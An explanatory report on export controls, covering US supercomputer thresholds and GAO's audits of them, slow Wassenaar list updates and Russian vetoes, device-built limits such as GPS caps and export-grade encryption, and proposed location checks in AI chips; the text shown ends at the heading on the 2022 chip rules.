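Each time the lower bound passes the computing power that one group of uses needs, the upper bound moves up to the next group. A government can therefore raise the threshold and still protect the more demanding uses, but it gives up a group each time. The power needed for any fixed problem also tends to fall as software improves, so the gap between the bounds narrows from both sides. Only new and more demanding uses can widen it again. In 1995 these included modelling underwater sound to detect submarines, which needed more than 20,000 MTOPS.

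The study left the choice of a threshold within the gap to policymakers. A cautious government would stay near the lower bound and control whatever it could. One that cared more about exports would look for a value above the performance of most machines on the market and below what most military uses required, though the study warned that there might be no such value.

The thresholds of January 1996 only partly fit this scheme. The limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (the group that included China and Russia) and 10,000 MTOPS for Tier 2 match the starting points of the two groups of uses. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in Tier 3 was less than half the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. One argument for it is that a threshold can make a sale to a weapons laboratory a crime even when it cannot keep the machine out, as with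 the sale by IBM's subsidiary to Arzamas-16.

### Foreign availability

The Export Administration Act of 1979 defines foreign availability narrowly. A product meets the definition if controlled countries can get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, in large enough quantities and of comparable enough quality to make the American control ineffective.

By that standard, GAO found very little of it in 1998. Three Japanese companies competed with American makers worldwide, but two said they had sold nothing to Tier 3. A German firm had sold a few machines above 2,000 MTOPS there, and a British firm had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls of their own. American companies could not name any Tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign maker.

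The buyer countries' own machines were weaker still. American officials rated China's at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, though China claimed 13,000 for its newest. One official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000. Foreign supply alone would have justified a lower bound of perhaps 2,500 MTOPS. The Stanford figure of 4,000 to 5,000 was based on American machines that might be resold or upgraded undetected.

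The Commerce Department therefore rejected the legal test as an outdated "Cold War concept" and based its case on "worldwide" availability, which includes American machines. GAO replied that Commerce's own March 1998 report to Congress had said the key to effective controls was setting them above the level of foreign availability. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

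Commerce was right that it makes no difference to a laboratory in China where a second-hand server was made, but it does matter to the government that sets the threshold. Washington could only negotiate over Japanese machines, whereas its own rules affected how many American machines were in circulation. If officials raise a threshold because American machines are widely available, more of them will go abroad, which strengthens the case for raising it again.

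Strict controls can also create foreign availability. India got an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, Indian engineers then built their own machines from Western chips, partly because they resented the cost and conditions of foreign ones. About thirty of these Param computers went to users in India and abroad, including some in Russia.

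### Clustering

A buyer could also get computing power by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster. The software that coordinated them was free on the internet and no easier to control than the computers.

How much computing power a cluster adds depends on the task. A 1998 desktop with a 350-megahertz Pentium II rated about 408 MTOPS, so a hundred of them had a combined rating of roughly 40,000, nearly twice that of the largest Cray in the Stanford study. Nearly all of that total is usable for testing encryption keys. But every attempt to divide up the calculation that simulates the noise of water flowing past a submarine failed, and in 1995 only a sixteen-processor Cray could run it adequately. For problems between these extremes, tests that Goodman and colleagues cite usually showed good gains up to about eight or twelve machines and little beyond that.

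For that reason they left clusters out of the lower bound and calculated it from single servers with shared memory, which can handle almost any problem. This was sensible, but the lower bound really differed by application. Clustering had pushed it far higher for codebreaking than for submarine design, and one threshold in MTOPS cannot follow both. They also foresaw a worse case, in which the industry stopped building powerful computers as single products and assembled them from parts that could not be controlled. Control depends on a gap between the strongest ordinary machine and the strongest machine of any kind, and that gap would then disappear.

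### What the auditors found

GAO examined the evidence for the premises of ability and control several times, and each time found much of it missing.

In its 1998 review, GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, gave only vague values for the qualities that make a machine hard to track, and did not estimate what tracking would cost. The government had also asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use such computers, but the study described only American uses. The lead author explained that the government did not collect the necessary data.

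The Pentagon had made no threat assessment because, a former official said, nobody had asked it for one. Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories already had information on how other countries could use the machines, but the administration did not draw on it for the decision. An Energy Department study in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds changed, found that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain from such machines, especially under a ban on testing. It also found that India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data for the calculations.

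The Defense Department replied that it had "considered" the risks and that the Stanford study was one source among many. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that they consistently cited only the Stanford study. Commerce replied that computing power was secondary for many military uses and that computers were not a "choke point" for making weapons. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce could point only to the Stanford study. In its own list of critical technologies, the Defense Department described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare.

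Before the next increase, Congress had written the missing questions into the 1998 Act. The president's report of July 1999 covered the machines' availability and military uses, and it discussed the importance of a healthy American computer industry when it addressed the effect on national security. GAO concluded that the report met two of the three requirements. Commerce and Defense disagreed, arguing that the armed forces depend on the computer industry and that its market share is therefore a security question.

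The president's report acknowledged that computers of every speed had military uses, so no speed threshold could separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The new thresholds were justified only by the claim that machines below them were "widely available" and therefore uncontrollable. Neither the law nor the report defined either term, and when GAO asked Commerce to define them, Commerce answered that they required judgment.

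GAO's later reviews of the 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS and the 2006 change to APP found similar gaps in the justifications.

### Were the machines really uncontrollable?

The 1999 increase is a good test, because both sides produced figures for the four- and eight-processor Pentium servers behind it. The Defense Department said that makers would produce them in the millions. GAO cited an industry forecast of about 550,000 four-processor servers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers in 2000. It also found that buyers needed the company's help to add a Pentium III to an eight-processor server, and that most of the machines would stay in the United States and allied countries with similar controls.

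GAO's figures still support the administration on the main point. If machines become difficult to track once there are between 200 and several thousand of them, 200,000 a year is far too many. The administration's case was weak on timing, because eight-processor Pentium servers had only just reached the market in the summer of 1999, and the threshold of 12,300 anticipated a faster version due in 2000. Under the Stanford rule of two years from first shipment, that version would have become uncontrollable in about 2002.

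Yet the same study had forecast a lower bound above 16,000 before 2000, which makes 12,300 look cautious. It based that forecast on a different kind of machine, large workstation servers with up to 64 processors. The study thus supported two answers several years apart, depending on which product an official chose as the benchmark, which is why GAO's request for definitions mattered.

The premise of need gives a clearer result. In 1998 Goodman and other researchers published a follow-up study with new estimates of the computing power behind particular military uses. GAO reproduced some of them, and they can be set beside the dates on which the threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 passed them:

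| Military use | MTOPS | Threshold passed it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of a new strike aircraft; detecting submarines by means other than sound | 4,000–6,000 | January 1996 |
| Modelling the seabed in shallow water for submarine design; infrared detection of missiles from ships | 8,000–9,000 | August 1999 |
| Regional weather models; image processing | 10,000–12,000 | August 1999 |
| Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500–17,500 | March 2000 |
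| Effect of blasts on underground structures; advanced aircraft design | 20,000–22,000 | October 2000 |

Within five years the threshold had risen above the level listed for every use. For most of that time, sales to military buyers required licences at lower performance levels, but this protection depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the United States approved 1,924 high-performance computers and upgrades for export to China. Only 48, rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, needed a licence because of a possible military or other sensitive use.

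### Giving up control without counting the cost

The evidence suggests both that the government released the machines without finding out what they would make possible and that it was admitting it could no longer control them. The president's 1999 report said in effect that the released computers had military uses and that Washington would have kept control of them if it could. That admission was probably honest for the four-processor servers, but it does not excuse leaving out the effect on security, which the law required the report to cover.

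Commerce's position implies that there is little point in assessing a danger that a licence cannot prevent. But a government can also respond with countermeasures, and Goodman and colleagues went through those the United States would need if its rivals caught up. It would need better sensors against quieter enemy submarines, and different flight paths or costly changes to aircraft against better enemy radar. These take years to prepare, so the armed forces had good reason to want to know which advantages they were about to lose.

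An assessment could also have shown whether tighter controls were worth their cost, which nobody could judge without knowing how the computers would be used in the wrong hands. In 1998 GAO found no government review of the alternatives, although researchers had suggested some. One was to judge each computer by the highest rating its owner could reach by upgrading it. Another was to make exporters physically alter machines bound for Tier 3 so that nobody could add processors. The 1998 follow-up study favoured using the highest attainable rating, and GAO took this to mean that some supposedly uncontrollable machines could be controlled.

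The cost to exporters was just as uncertain. GAO pointed out that only 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports went to Tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997, and that the president's report had not shown that licences were a serious burden. American firms shipped 220 machines to Tier 3 in that period. In a period of the same length from November 1997, the government approved 4,092 exports there. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because approvals include processor upgrades and some sales that never happened, but the market was plainly growing fast enough to matter to the industry.

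The Stanford study had suggested that the government list the military uses that no computer whose export could not be controlled could handle well at reasonable cost. The government would add new uses as they appeared and remove each one that such computers became able to handle. The list would have been the reason for having a threshold, and officials would have known to abolish the control if the list became empty.

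## Why are the Wassenaar control lists slow to change?

The United States could raise its own licensing thresholds for computers within months, subject to waiting periods that Congress had set. The underlying control list changed more slowly because the United States shares most of it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and any of the 42 members can block a change.

### From proposal to law

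One government proposes a change, and officials from the member states then argue over the wording and the numbers in the Experts Group. This group prepares recommendations for the plenary, a meeting of all the members that normally takes place once a year, usually in December, according to NTI. In 2023, an expert group met in October and the plenary followed on 30 November. If no state objects, the change goes onto the common list, and each government then has to write it into its own law.

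The computer threshold of 190,000 MTOPS went through this whole process. The United States began applying it through a licence exception in March 2002. The Wassenaar members agreed to it that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the American control list on 10 December 2003, almost two years after President Bush announced it.

A delay of nine months to a year between the vote and the law is common:

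| Agreed at Wassenaar | Change | In force | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2002 | computer threshold of 190,000 MTOPS | US, 10 December 2003 | 12 months |
| December 2005 | APP replaces CTP as the computer measure | US, 24 April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2005 | the year's other changes | US, 7 September 2006 | 9 months |
| December 2017 | the year's changes | US, 24 October 2018 | 10 months |
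| December 2025 | the year's changes | EU, 20 November 2026 | 11 months |

Part of this delay is by choice. The United States enacted the new computer formula from the December 2005 package separately, in four months, but did not enact the rest until September 2006 (Federal Register, 2006).

In the EU, the European Commission drafts the update, and the Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. For the changes agreed in December 2025, the Commission adopted its text on 14 September 2026, so nine of the eleven months had passed before the objection period began. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) notes that Norway, which belongs to Wassenaar but not to the EU, updates its own list after the EU does.

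Even if no member objects, a control can take effect two and a half years after the machine it covers goes on sale. Suppose a new kind of machine goes on sale in the spring, too late for that year's proposals. A government proposes a control the following year, the members adopt it in December, and national laws follow the next autumn. If the speed of such machines doubles every year, as the American computer thresholds roughly did in the 1990s, a threshold based on the original model is nearly six times too low by the time it takes effect. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter on the events of 2023, makes the general point that technology moves so fast that updates are partly out of date by the time members agree on them.

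### Too strict and too lax at the same time

Removing an entry or raising a threshold requires the same unanimous vote as adding an entry, so a single member can also keep an old control in place.

In December 2025 the members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems from the list because they no longer saw any military significance in them, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also revised the entries on lasers, including types that car makers and shipyards often use. In the EU, National Law Review reports, the general threshold for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, but only on 20 November 2026. The underwater lights stayed on the EU list until the same day. For most of a year, European firms had to comply with controls that their own governments had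 agreed to drop. The members don't publish their proposals or votes, so outsiders cannot tell how long these changes had been waiting before then.

In late 2025 the Wassenaar list required a licence for some underwater lamps but had no entry for quantum computers, which use quantum effects to solve some problems, including codebreaking, that would be too hard for ordinary computers.

A government can reduce both problems on its own. It can ease an old control with a licence exception, as the United States did for computers, and it can put a new item on its national list before the other members agree. The second option is harder on its exporters, who then need licences for products that competitors abroad can sell without one.

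### What Russia blocked, and what it let through

Russia has been a member since the Arrangement began. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, every new control still needed the agreement of both Russia and the governments arming Ukraine.

The public evidence about Russia's votes comes almost entirely from Western sources. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies, citing a public talk by Alan Estevez, who was then in charge of American dual-use controls. In March 2023 the Netherlands announced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and said it would also propose them at Wassenaar. The Dutch trade minister warned at the time that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. According to a European Parliament research briefing, as reported in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export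 control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), Russia blocked controls on a set of technologies that the EU later controlled by itself, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

Russia has a direct interest in blocking new entries. The EU's dual-use list follows Wassenaar, and EU sanctions ban exports of goods on that list to Russia, subject to some exceptions. If Russia agreed to a new entry, it would therefore probably be extending the ban on exports to itself.

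Even so, the members kept adopting changes:

| Plenary | New controls | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 November–1 December 2022 | supersonic flight technology; a type of motor for submarines | updates on high-performance computers, some lasers, satellite-navigation jammers |
| 30 November 2023 | equipment for making certain electronic components | updates on high-performance electronics; clarifications on sonar, encryption and other items |
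| 4–5 December 2024 | suborbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | clarifications on submersible vehicles, directed-energy weapons and a chipmaking material |
| 3–4 December 2025 | none announced | updates on lasers, cameras, ceramic composites; removal of the sensors and underwater systems |

The rows for the first three years come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). Because of the pandemic, the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 4 December.

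Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) therefore overstates Russia's obstruction when it describes the country as having "consistently vetoed" additions since 2022. Russia accepted controls on submarine motors and suborbital spacecraft, which are hardly trivial. It seems to have refused the items in quantum computing and chips that mattered most to the United States and its allies, while other work continued. But the members announced no new control in 2025, for the first time in these four years, so the situation may be getting worse.

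The members also need consensus to admit a new state. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* blames Russia for keeping Montenegro out. The European Commission said only that one participating country had blocked Albania's accession.

Russia's veto only partly explains the slow pace. SIPRI noted in June 2026 that negotiating additions often takes a long time even without a veto. By 2023, members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years.

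### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Governments that could not get an item onto the common list began adding it to their national lists. Akin counts the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among the European countries that introduced such controls in the two years before September 2025. Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Canada controlled quantum computers and advanced chips in 2024.

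Although each government legislated separately, several used the same threshold for quantum computers. It starts at 34 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and also depends on the error rate. In the American version of September 2024, a machine with 34 qubits needs a licence only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 of the basic operations that link two qubits. The error-rate limit for the licence requirement rises with the number of qubits, and from 2,000 qubits upwards a machine needs a licence whatever its error rate. The governments gave little public explanation of why the control starts at 34. The shared numbers would make sense if their experts had drafted the text together, and SIPRI confirms that states used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that they later adopted nationally.

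The United States encouraged other countries to match its rules by creating a licence exception for exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls. It could also act without its partners. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. In October 2023, after ASML had cooperated with American restrictions on its newest equipment, the United States extended its own controls to two older generations of machines that only ASML made. Many Europeans responded by calling for a common EU approach.

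### The EU update of September 2025

The EU faced a legal constraint that the US did not. Under Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation, the Commission's amendments to the dual-use list must follow commitments that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes". As long as everyone took this to mean decisions made by the regimes themselves, a Russian veto at Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU list.

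In a white paper of 24 January 2024, the European Commission proposed a different reading of the rules, under which it could add an item that the regime had discussed but not adopted to the EU list if member states committed to controlling it. The states made such commitments on 23 May 2025. On 8 September the Commission adopted an update covering quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, and the Parliament had until 8 November to object. The new entries are numbered separately, as the "500 series", which distinguishes them from entries that all Wassenaar members have agreed on.

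This method was meant to avoid delay but was still slow. The update came twenty months after the white paper and three and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine. The United States had controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022.

The second round went faster. The member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting controls took effect about seven months later, on 20 November. They cover additional kinds of data-centre chips and chipmaking tools. The same update also narrowed a control from the first round. It kept complete quantum computers on the list but released some of the technology for developing and producing them. The EU made this correction little more than a year after introducing the control, without asking the other Wassenaar members.

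On 1 September 2026, South Korea added about eighty changes from the four export control regimes to its lists, according to Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). Yulchon, a Korean law firm, includes advanced chips among them, although Russia had reportedly blocked chip controls at Wassenaar. The members may have agreed to these controls without mentioning it in their public statements, but more likely "regime update" has become a loose label that also covers controls only some members accepted.

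### Proposals for a group without Russia

Officials at a January 2024 meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council discussed excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises an analysis by CSIS, which calls the idea "Wassenaar minus one". Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. CSIS also expects Russia not to leave voluntarily, because membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that would harm its interests.

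A smaller group that meets alongside the Arrangement would be more practical than the entirely new regime that some American writers have proposed. The argument for either is that it would act faster. CSIS attributes the Arrangement's delays to its unanimity rule and its habit of holding one plenary a year. The governments of a dozen countries that make most of the world's advanced chips and quantum computers could meet when needed and change a threshold when a new product appeared.

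Supporters of the consensus rule reply that a control works only if the other suppliers apply it. When all 42 members list an item, a firm that loses a sale in one country knows that its rivals in the other 41 face a similar rule, though each government still makes its own licensing decisions. If a smaller group adopts the control instead, its firms can't be sure that rivals in the excluded countries face a similar rule.

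How much a supplier's absence from a control matters depends on the product. Russia builds submarines, sonar and rockets, so a control on submarine motors that did not commit Russia would leave out an important supplier. Russia makes no lithography machines that compete with ASML's, so its absence from a control on those would matter very little, and the Dutch government could stop most of the trade alone. For quantum computers, the missing supplier is China, which is not a Wassenaar member. China applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled over members' concerns about Chinese exports. SIPRI suggests reviewing it as one way to draw China back towards common standards. Admitting China would bring a far larger supplier than Russia under the common list, but would also add another government with a veto.

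Another argument for keeping the Wassenaar lists is their legitimacy. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, calls them "not only a global standard but a public good", because countries outside the Arrangement copy them. Molnár heads the Arrangement's secretariat and so has an interest in saying this, but the EU and Norway do base their lists on Wassenaar's, and the secretariat holds regular talks with 45 countries outside the Arrangement. Unlike CoCom's lists, Wassenaar's are not aimed at one bloc. China and several developing countries already complain at the United Nations that export control regimes keep technology from poorer states. A group whose obvious purpose was to restrict sales to China would make that complaint more persuasive.

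SIPRI, which wants to preserve the regimes, regards the Russian veto as arguably their most significant problem but accepts that they were slow before it. The Commission, which wanted a way around the veto, found that separate national controls risk "an incoherent patchwork". More than half of the EU's member states have their own controls beyond the common list. Since most dual-use goods move freely inside the EU, a firm can buy a product in a country that controls its export, move it to one that does not, and ship it abroad from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". The 500 series closes this gap inside the EU for the items it covers, but not between the EU and the rest of the world.

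A smaller group would also save less time than its supporters hope. It would remove the veto and could remove the wait for December, but governments would still take months to change their own laws.

Support for a formal new group has been weak, and SIPRI sees the lack of progress as a sign that the existing regimes do something the alternatives would not. For now, experts from many countries draft controls at Wassenaar, and willing governments then enact them at home. This requires the experts to keep meeting, but in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments.

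## What happens when a limit is built into the device?

When a government changes a threshold, exporters can follow the new value the next day, but products designed around the old one stay as they are. This matters most when the maker has built the threshold into the product as a limit on what it can do. Civilian GPS receivers are the best-known example. Many stop reporting their position above 18,000 metres or 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second), although the United States dropped those figures from its list of military goods in 2014.

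### How a receiver enforces the cap

A GPS receiver times radio signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences. It gets its speed from the small shift in the signals' frequency that movement causes. Its software then compares the results with stored limits and, if they exceed those limits, does not output the position it has already calculated.

A receiver can fail on a rocket without reaching its built-in limit. Strong vibration can disturb cheap receivers, and at very high speeds the signal's frequency shift can exceed what they can track.

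### Where the figures came from

Engineers and hobbyists call these caps "CoCom limits", after the Cold War committee, but judging by the regulations, they come from the missile regime. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2017) reproduces an old version of the regime's annex that covers satellite receivers able to navigate at speeds above 515 metres per second and altitudes above 18 kilometres. It also gives these limits as 1,000 nautical miles per hour and 60,000 feet, so the drafters probably started with round numbers in aviation units.

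The CoCom rules on GPS receivers that took effect in September 1991 reportedly depended on whether a receiver could decrypt signals or use an antenna that resists jamming, not on speed or altitude. American GPS makers are said to have proposed the speed and altitude figures to the missile regime's governments, to distinguish commercial receivers from those that could guide a ballistic missile. The evidence for the makers' role is second-hand and much weaker than the evidence from the regulations.

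The United States also put the figures on its Munitions List, which the State Department runs under stricter rules than the Commerce Department's. The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001) sent exporters to the State Department for receivers designed to work "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". A maker could avoid the State Department's rules, which were expensive for small firms, by installing a cap that kept its receiver below the threshold, though these texts did not require one. An American official quoted by the trade magazine Inside GNSS put the minimum registration fee at $2,250 a year, even for a firm that exported nothing.

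### Either value, or both?

Both texts join the two values with "and". Read literally, they cover only a receiver that works when it is above both values at the same time, so a maker could avoid the control by shutting off the output only in that case. Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH*, a short article in a hobbyist magazine, reports that some makers did this while others cut the output as soon as the receiver passed either value. The difference matters for some flights (the figures are approximate):

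| Flight | Speed | Altitude | Cap at either value | Cap only at both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 11 km | works | works |
| Concorde | 600 m/s | 17 km | stops | works |
| Weather balloon | 30 m/s | 30 km | stops | works |
| Satellite in low orbit | 7,600 m/s | 500 km | stops | stops |

The makers who chose the stricter cap probably did so because it was safe under any reading of the rule and affected hardly any of their customers. The few who flew above 18 kilometres were mostly scientists, students and amateurs with balloons, which commonly climb to about 30 kilometres. With the stricter cap, they lost track of the balloon for the highest part of the flight and had to hope that the receiver would start again on the way down. One reader of the article wrote that balloonists kept a list of receivers with the looser cap.

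Another reader concluded that the caps were a myth, claiming that a receiver costing less than $60 had tracked an amateur rocket throughout a flight that reached two and a half times the speed of sound and an altitude of 75,000 feet (about 22.9 kilometres). But the looser cap would allow this flight, if it happened as described. A rocket that coasts to 22.9 kilometres passes 18 kilometres at only about 310 metres per second, because it loses all its upward speed in the remaining 4.9 kilometres. It exceeded 515 metres per second only below 18 kilometres, so it never passed both limits at once.

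Satellite builders could not use receivers with either kind of cap, because a satellite in orbit is always far above both values. They needed receivers without the cap, which makers sold to customers who could document a legitimate use. Until 2014, such a receiver was also subject to the State Department's rules. Inside GNSS explains that adding one to an otherwise commercial satellite put the whole satellite under those rules.

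### From two values to one

By 2014 the missile regime had replaced the two values with a single speed of 600 metres per second, for receivers designed for use in the air. The State Department deleted the old text from its list, effective 10 November 2014 (Federal Register, 2014), and the new threshold went into entry 7A105 of the Commerce Department's list.

Dropping the altitude threshold made sense because speed alone identifies a ballistic missile. By the simple range formula used earlier, a missile needs a speed of about 1,700 metres per second to fly 300 kilometres, nearly three times the new threshold. Neither the old thresholds nor the new one restricts a receiver in a cruise missile, which typically flies close to the ground at about 250 metres per second. A separate clause covers receivers designed for missiles and drones that exceed the regime's range and payload thresholds, whatever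 their speed.

The division between the two American lists took longer to settle. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), published in October and effective from 31 December, moved military receivers from the category for spacecraft to the one for guidance equipment. The department kept control of receivers designed for military use, for decrypting the military GPS signal, for certain anti-jam antennas, or for missiles and drones above the missile threshold. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016), the vast majority of civil receivers met none of these criteria and fell under the Commerce Department's controls.

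The Commerce Department then forgot to update one of its own entries to match. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018) corrected the mistake two years later and added the missile regime's full text to entry 7A105. The bureau expected only twelve licence applications a year as a result. The April 2017 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still had the old speed and altitude figures in its copy of the annex.

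The annex that the MTCR (2024) adopted in March 2024 still contains the 600-metre threshold and gives no altitude value. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists that annex as one of the texts the EU control list follows. American rules on other receiver features have loosened further. The State Department announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it was removing anti-jam and anti-spoofing systems from the Munitions List.

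Receivers for spacecraft now have their own entry on the Commerce list. Exporters can send them to 37 allied countries under a licence exception, according to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a presentation by a Commerce Department official (Kim, 2022).

### Why the caps outlived the rule

The missile regime's text and the American entry no longer include an altitude cap, but makers of common receiver modules kept listing limits of 18,000 metres and 515 metres per second in their data sheets after 2014. The Swiss company u-blox allows up to 50,000 metres in its M8 receivers, which suits balloons, but limits speed to 500 metres per second, below the 600 that the rule now permits.

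Makers have little reason to change this. A receiver in a car or a phone will never reach either value, and few buyers ask for more. Changing the software means testing it again, and a lawyer would have to confirm that no other country still applies the old text. The popular name probably also helps the caps survive, because a maker who believes that "CoCom" requires them will not look in the missile regime's annex, which shows that they are obsolete.

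The caps had also become easier to avoid. The maker of a conventional receiver supplies the chip and its software together, and the customer can't easily alter either. A software receiver runs on an ordinary computer, which processes digitised radio signals with a program that its owner can often read and edit. A built-in limit works only while the people it is meant to restrain depend on a maker who applies it. The caps were therefore more likely to affect a student with a balloon, who usually bought a receiver off the shelf, than a state with a missile programme, which could build its own.

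### Thermal cameras with a slower picture

Firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers use thermal cameras, which form an image from heat instead of visible light. The dual-use lists have long exempted many uncooled models from their main camera entry if they take no more than nine pictures a second. Makers such as the American company FLIR have therefore sold the same camera in two versions, one capped just below nine pictures a second and one running at 30 or 60.

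A low frame rate handicaps a soldier more than an inspector. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2.2 metres between frames at nine frames per second, but only 33 centimetres at 60. The lower rate makes it hard to aim at the car but doesn't affect the inspection of a leaking wall. The cap therefore targets military use fairly well, though it also inconveniences people who film animals or fly drones.

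Drafters had trouble finding numbers that worked as well for imaging equipment. For the 2016 rule that moved the GPS receivers, the State Department first proposed technical parameters for certain night-vision goggles and other imaging systems, but companies showed that civil products met them. The department conceded that it could not yet state "objective technical criteria" to separate military from civil products, and instead based the distinction on whether the maker had designed the product for a military user.

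The frame-rate cap also sits in software, so the drafters of the dual-use lists added an entry for programs designed to remove it. That gives a government a case against anyone who exports such a program, but it does little to stop an owner who already has one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) widened its controls on some infrared software and technology in October 2016, the same month as the State Department's rule.

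### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies that wanted to sell software abroad produced weakened "export-grade" versions, typically with 40-bit secret keys, exchanged using 512-bit public keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in less than 20 minutes.

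Web browsers and servers had to work with both strong and weak encryption, so the protocol for secure web connections included both. Every connection began with the two computers agreeing on which to use. The United States lifted most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. Programmers left the weak modes in place because removing them might have cut off old software, and a modern browser would not choose them anyway.

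In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a browser and a server alter their opening messages. The server then used a 512-bit export-grade key, which faulty browsers accepted. By then anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key, the kind involved in FREAK, in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Logjam affected roughly 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

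The encryption rule was meant to weaken products sold to foreign buyers, but fifteen years after it ended, the weakness exposed users everywhere, including Americans. The rule had left a working weak mode in the product that someone other than the owner could switch on. The GPS cap did no comparable harm because it only made a receiver less useful to its owner.

### Location checks in AI chips

Makers have sold some AI chips with reduced performance to stay below American thresholds. Current proposals would leave performance alone and add a check on where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification in controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law and make exporters report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The purpose is to catch smuggling, in which a chip goes legally to one country and then on to another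 where exporting it directly would have required a licence.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Extra delay can only make the chip look further away. To make a chip in one country answer from another, a smuggler would have to extract the key. A GPS receiver would work poorly because satellite signals are weak indoors and a smuggler can fake them.

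Such a check would be harder to avoid than the GPS cap, because few companies make the most advanced AI chips and a buyer cannot replace one with a program on an ordinary computer, as users of software GPS receivers did. Honest owners would lose little, since data centres rarely move. But buyers can turn to suppliers whose chips lack the check, and suspicion alone may make them switch. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over alleged tracking and remote shutdown risks in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such functions.

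The encryption case is most relevant to what the check should be able to do. If a chip can only sign a number, an attacker who breaks the system can learn or fake its location. If the maker can also disable the chip remotely, the attacker may be able to shut down a data centre, so a chip that only reports its location is much safer than one with a remote off switch.

Congress would also have to decide when the requirement ends and what happens if a check fails, for example during a network fault. Manufacturers built two kinds of GPS receiver because they read the word "and" in the rule differently, and chip makers could likewise disagree about a vague requirement. Chips may stay in use for five years or more, and the government may stop controlling a model in that time. A requirement that expires with the control, and software that lets the owner turn off the check at that point, would avoid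 leaving another obsolete limit in working machines.

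## What did the 2022 and 2023 chip rules measure, and how did chip makers respond?

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It identified these chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that differed from a controlled one only in exchanging data more slowly. The government changed the criteria in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip below the new thresholds.

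An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and for a large model this takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. Inference, which means using the finished model to answer questions, can run on a few chips. Training and inference put different demands on a chip, and the dispute over the rules is largely about that difference.

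### The test of October 2022

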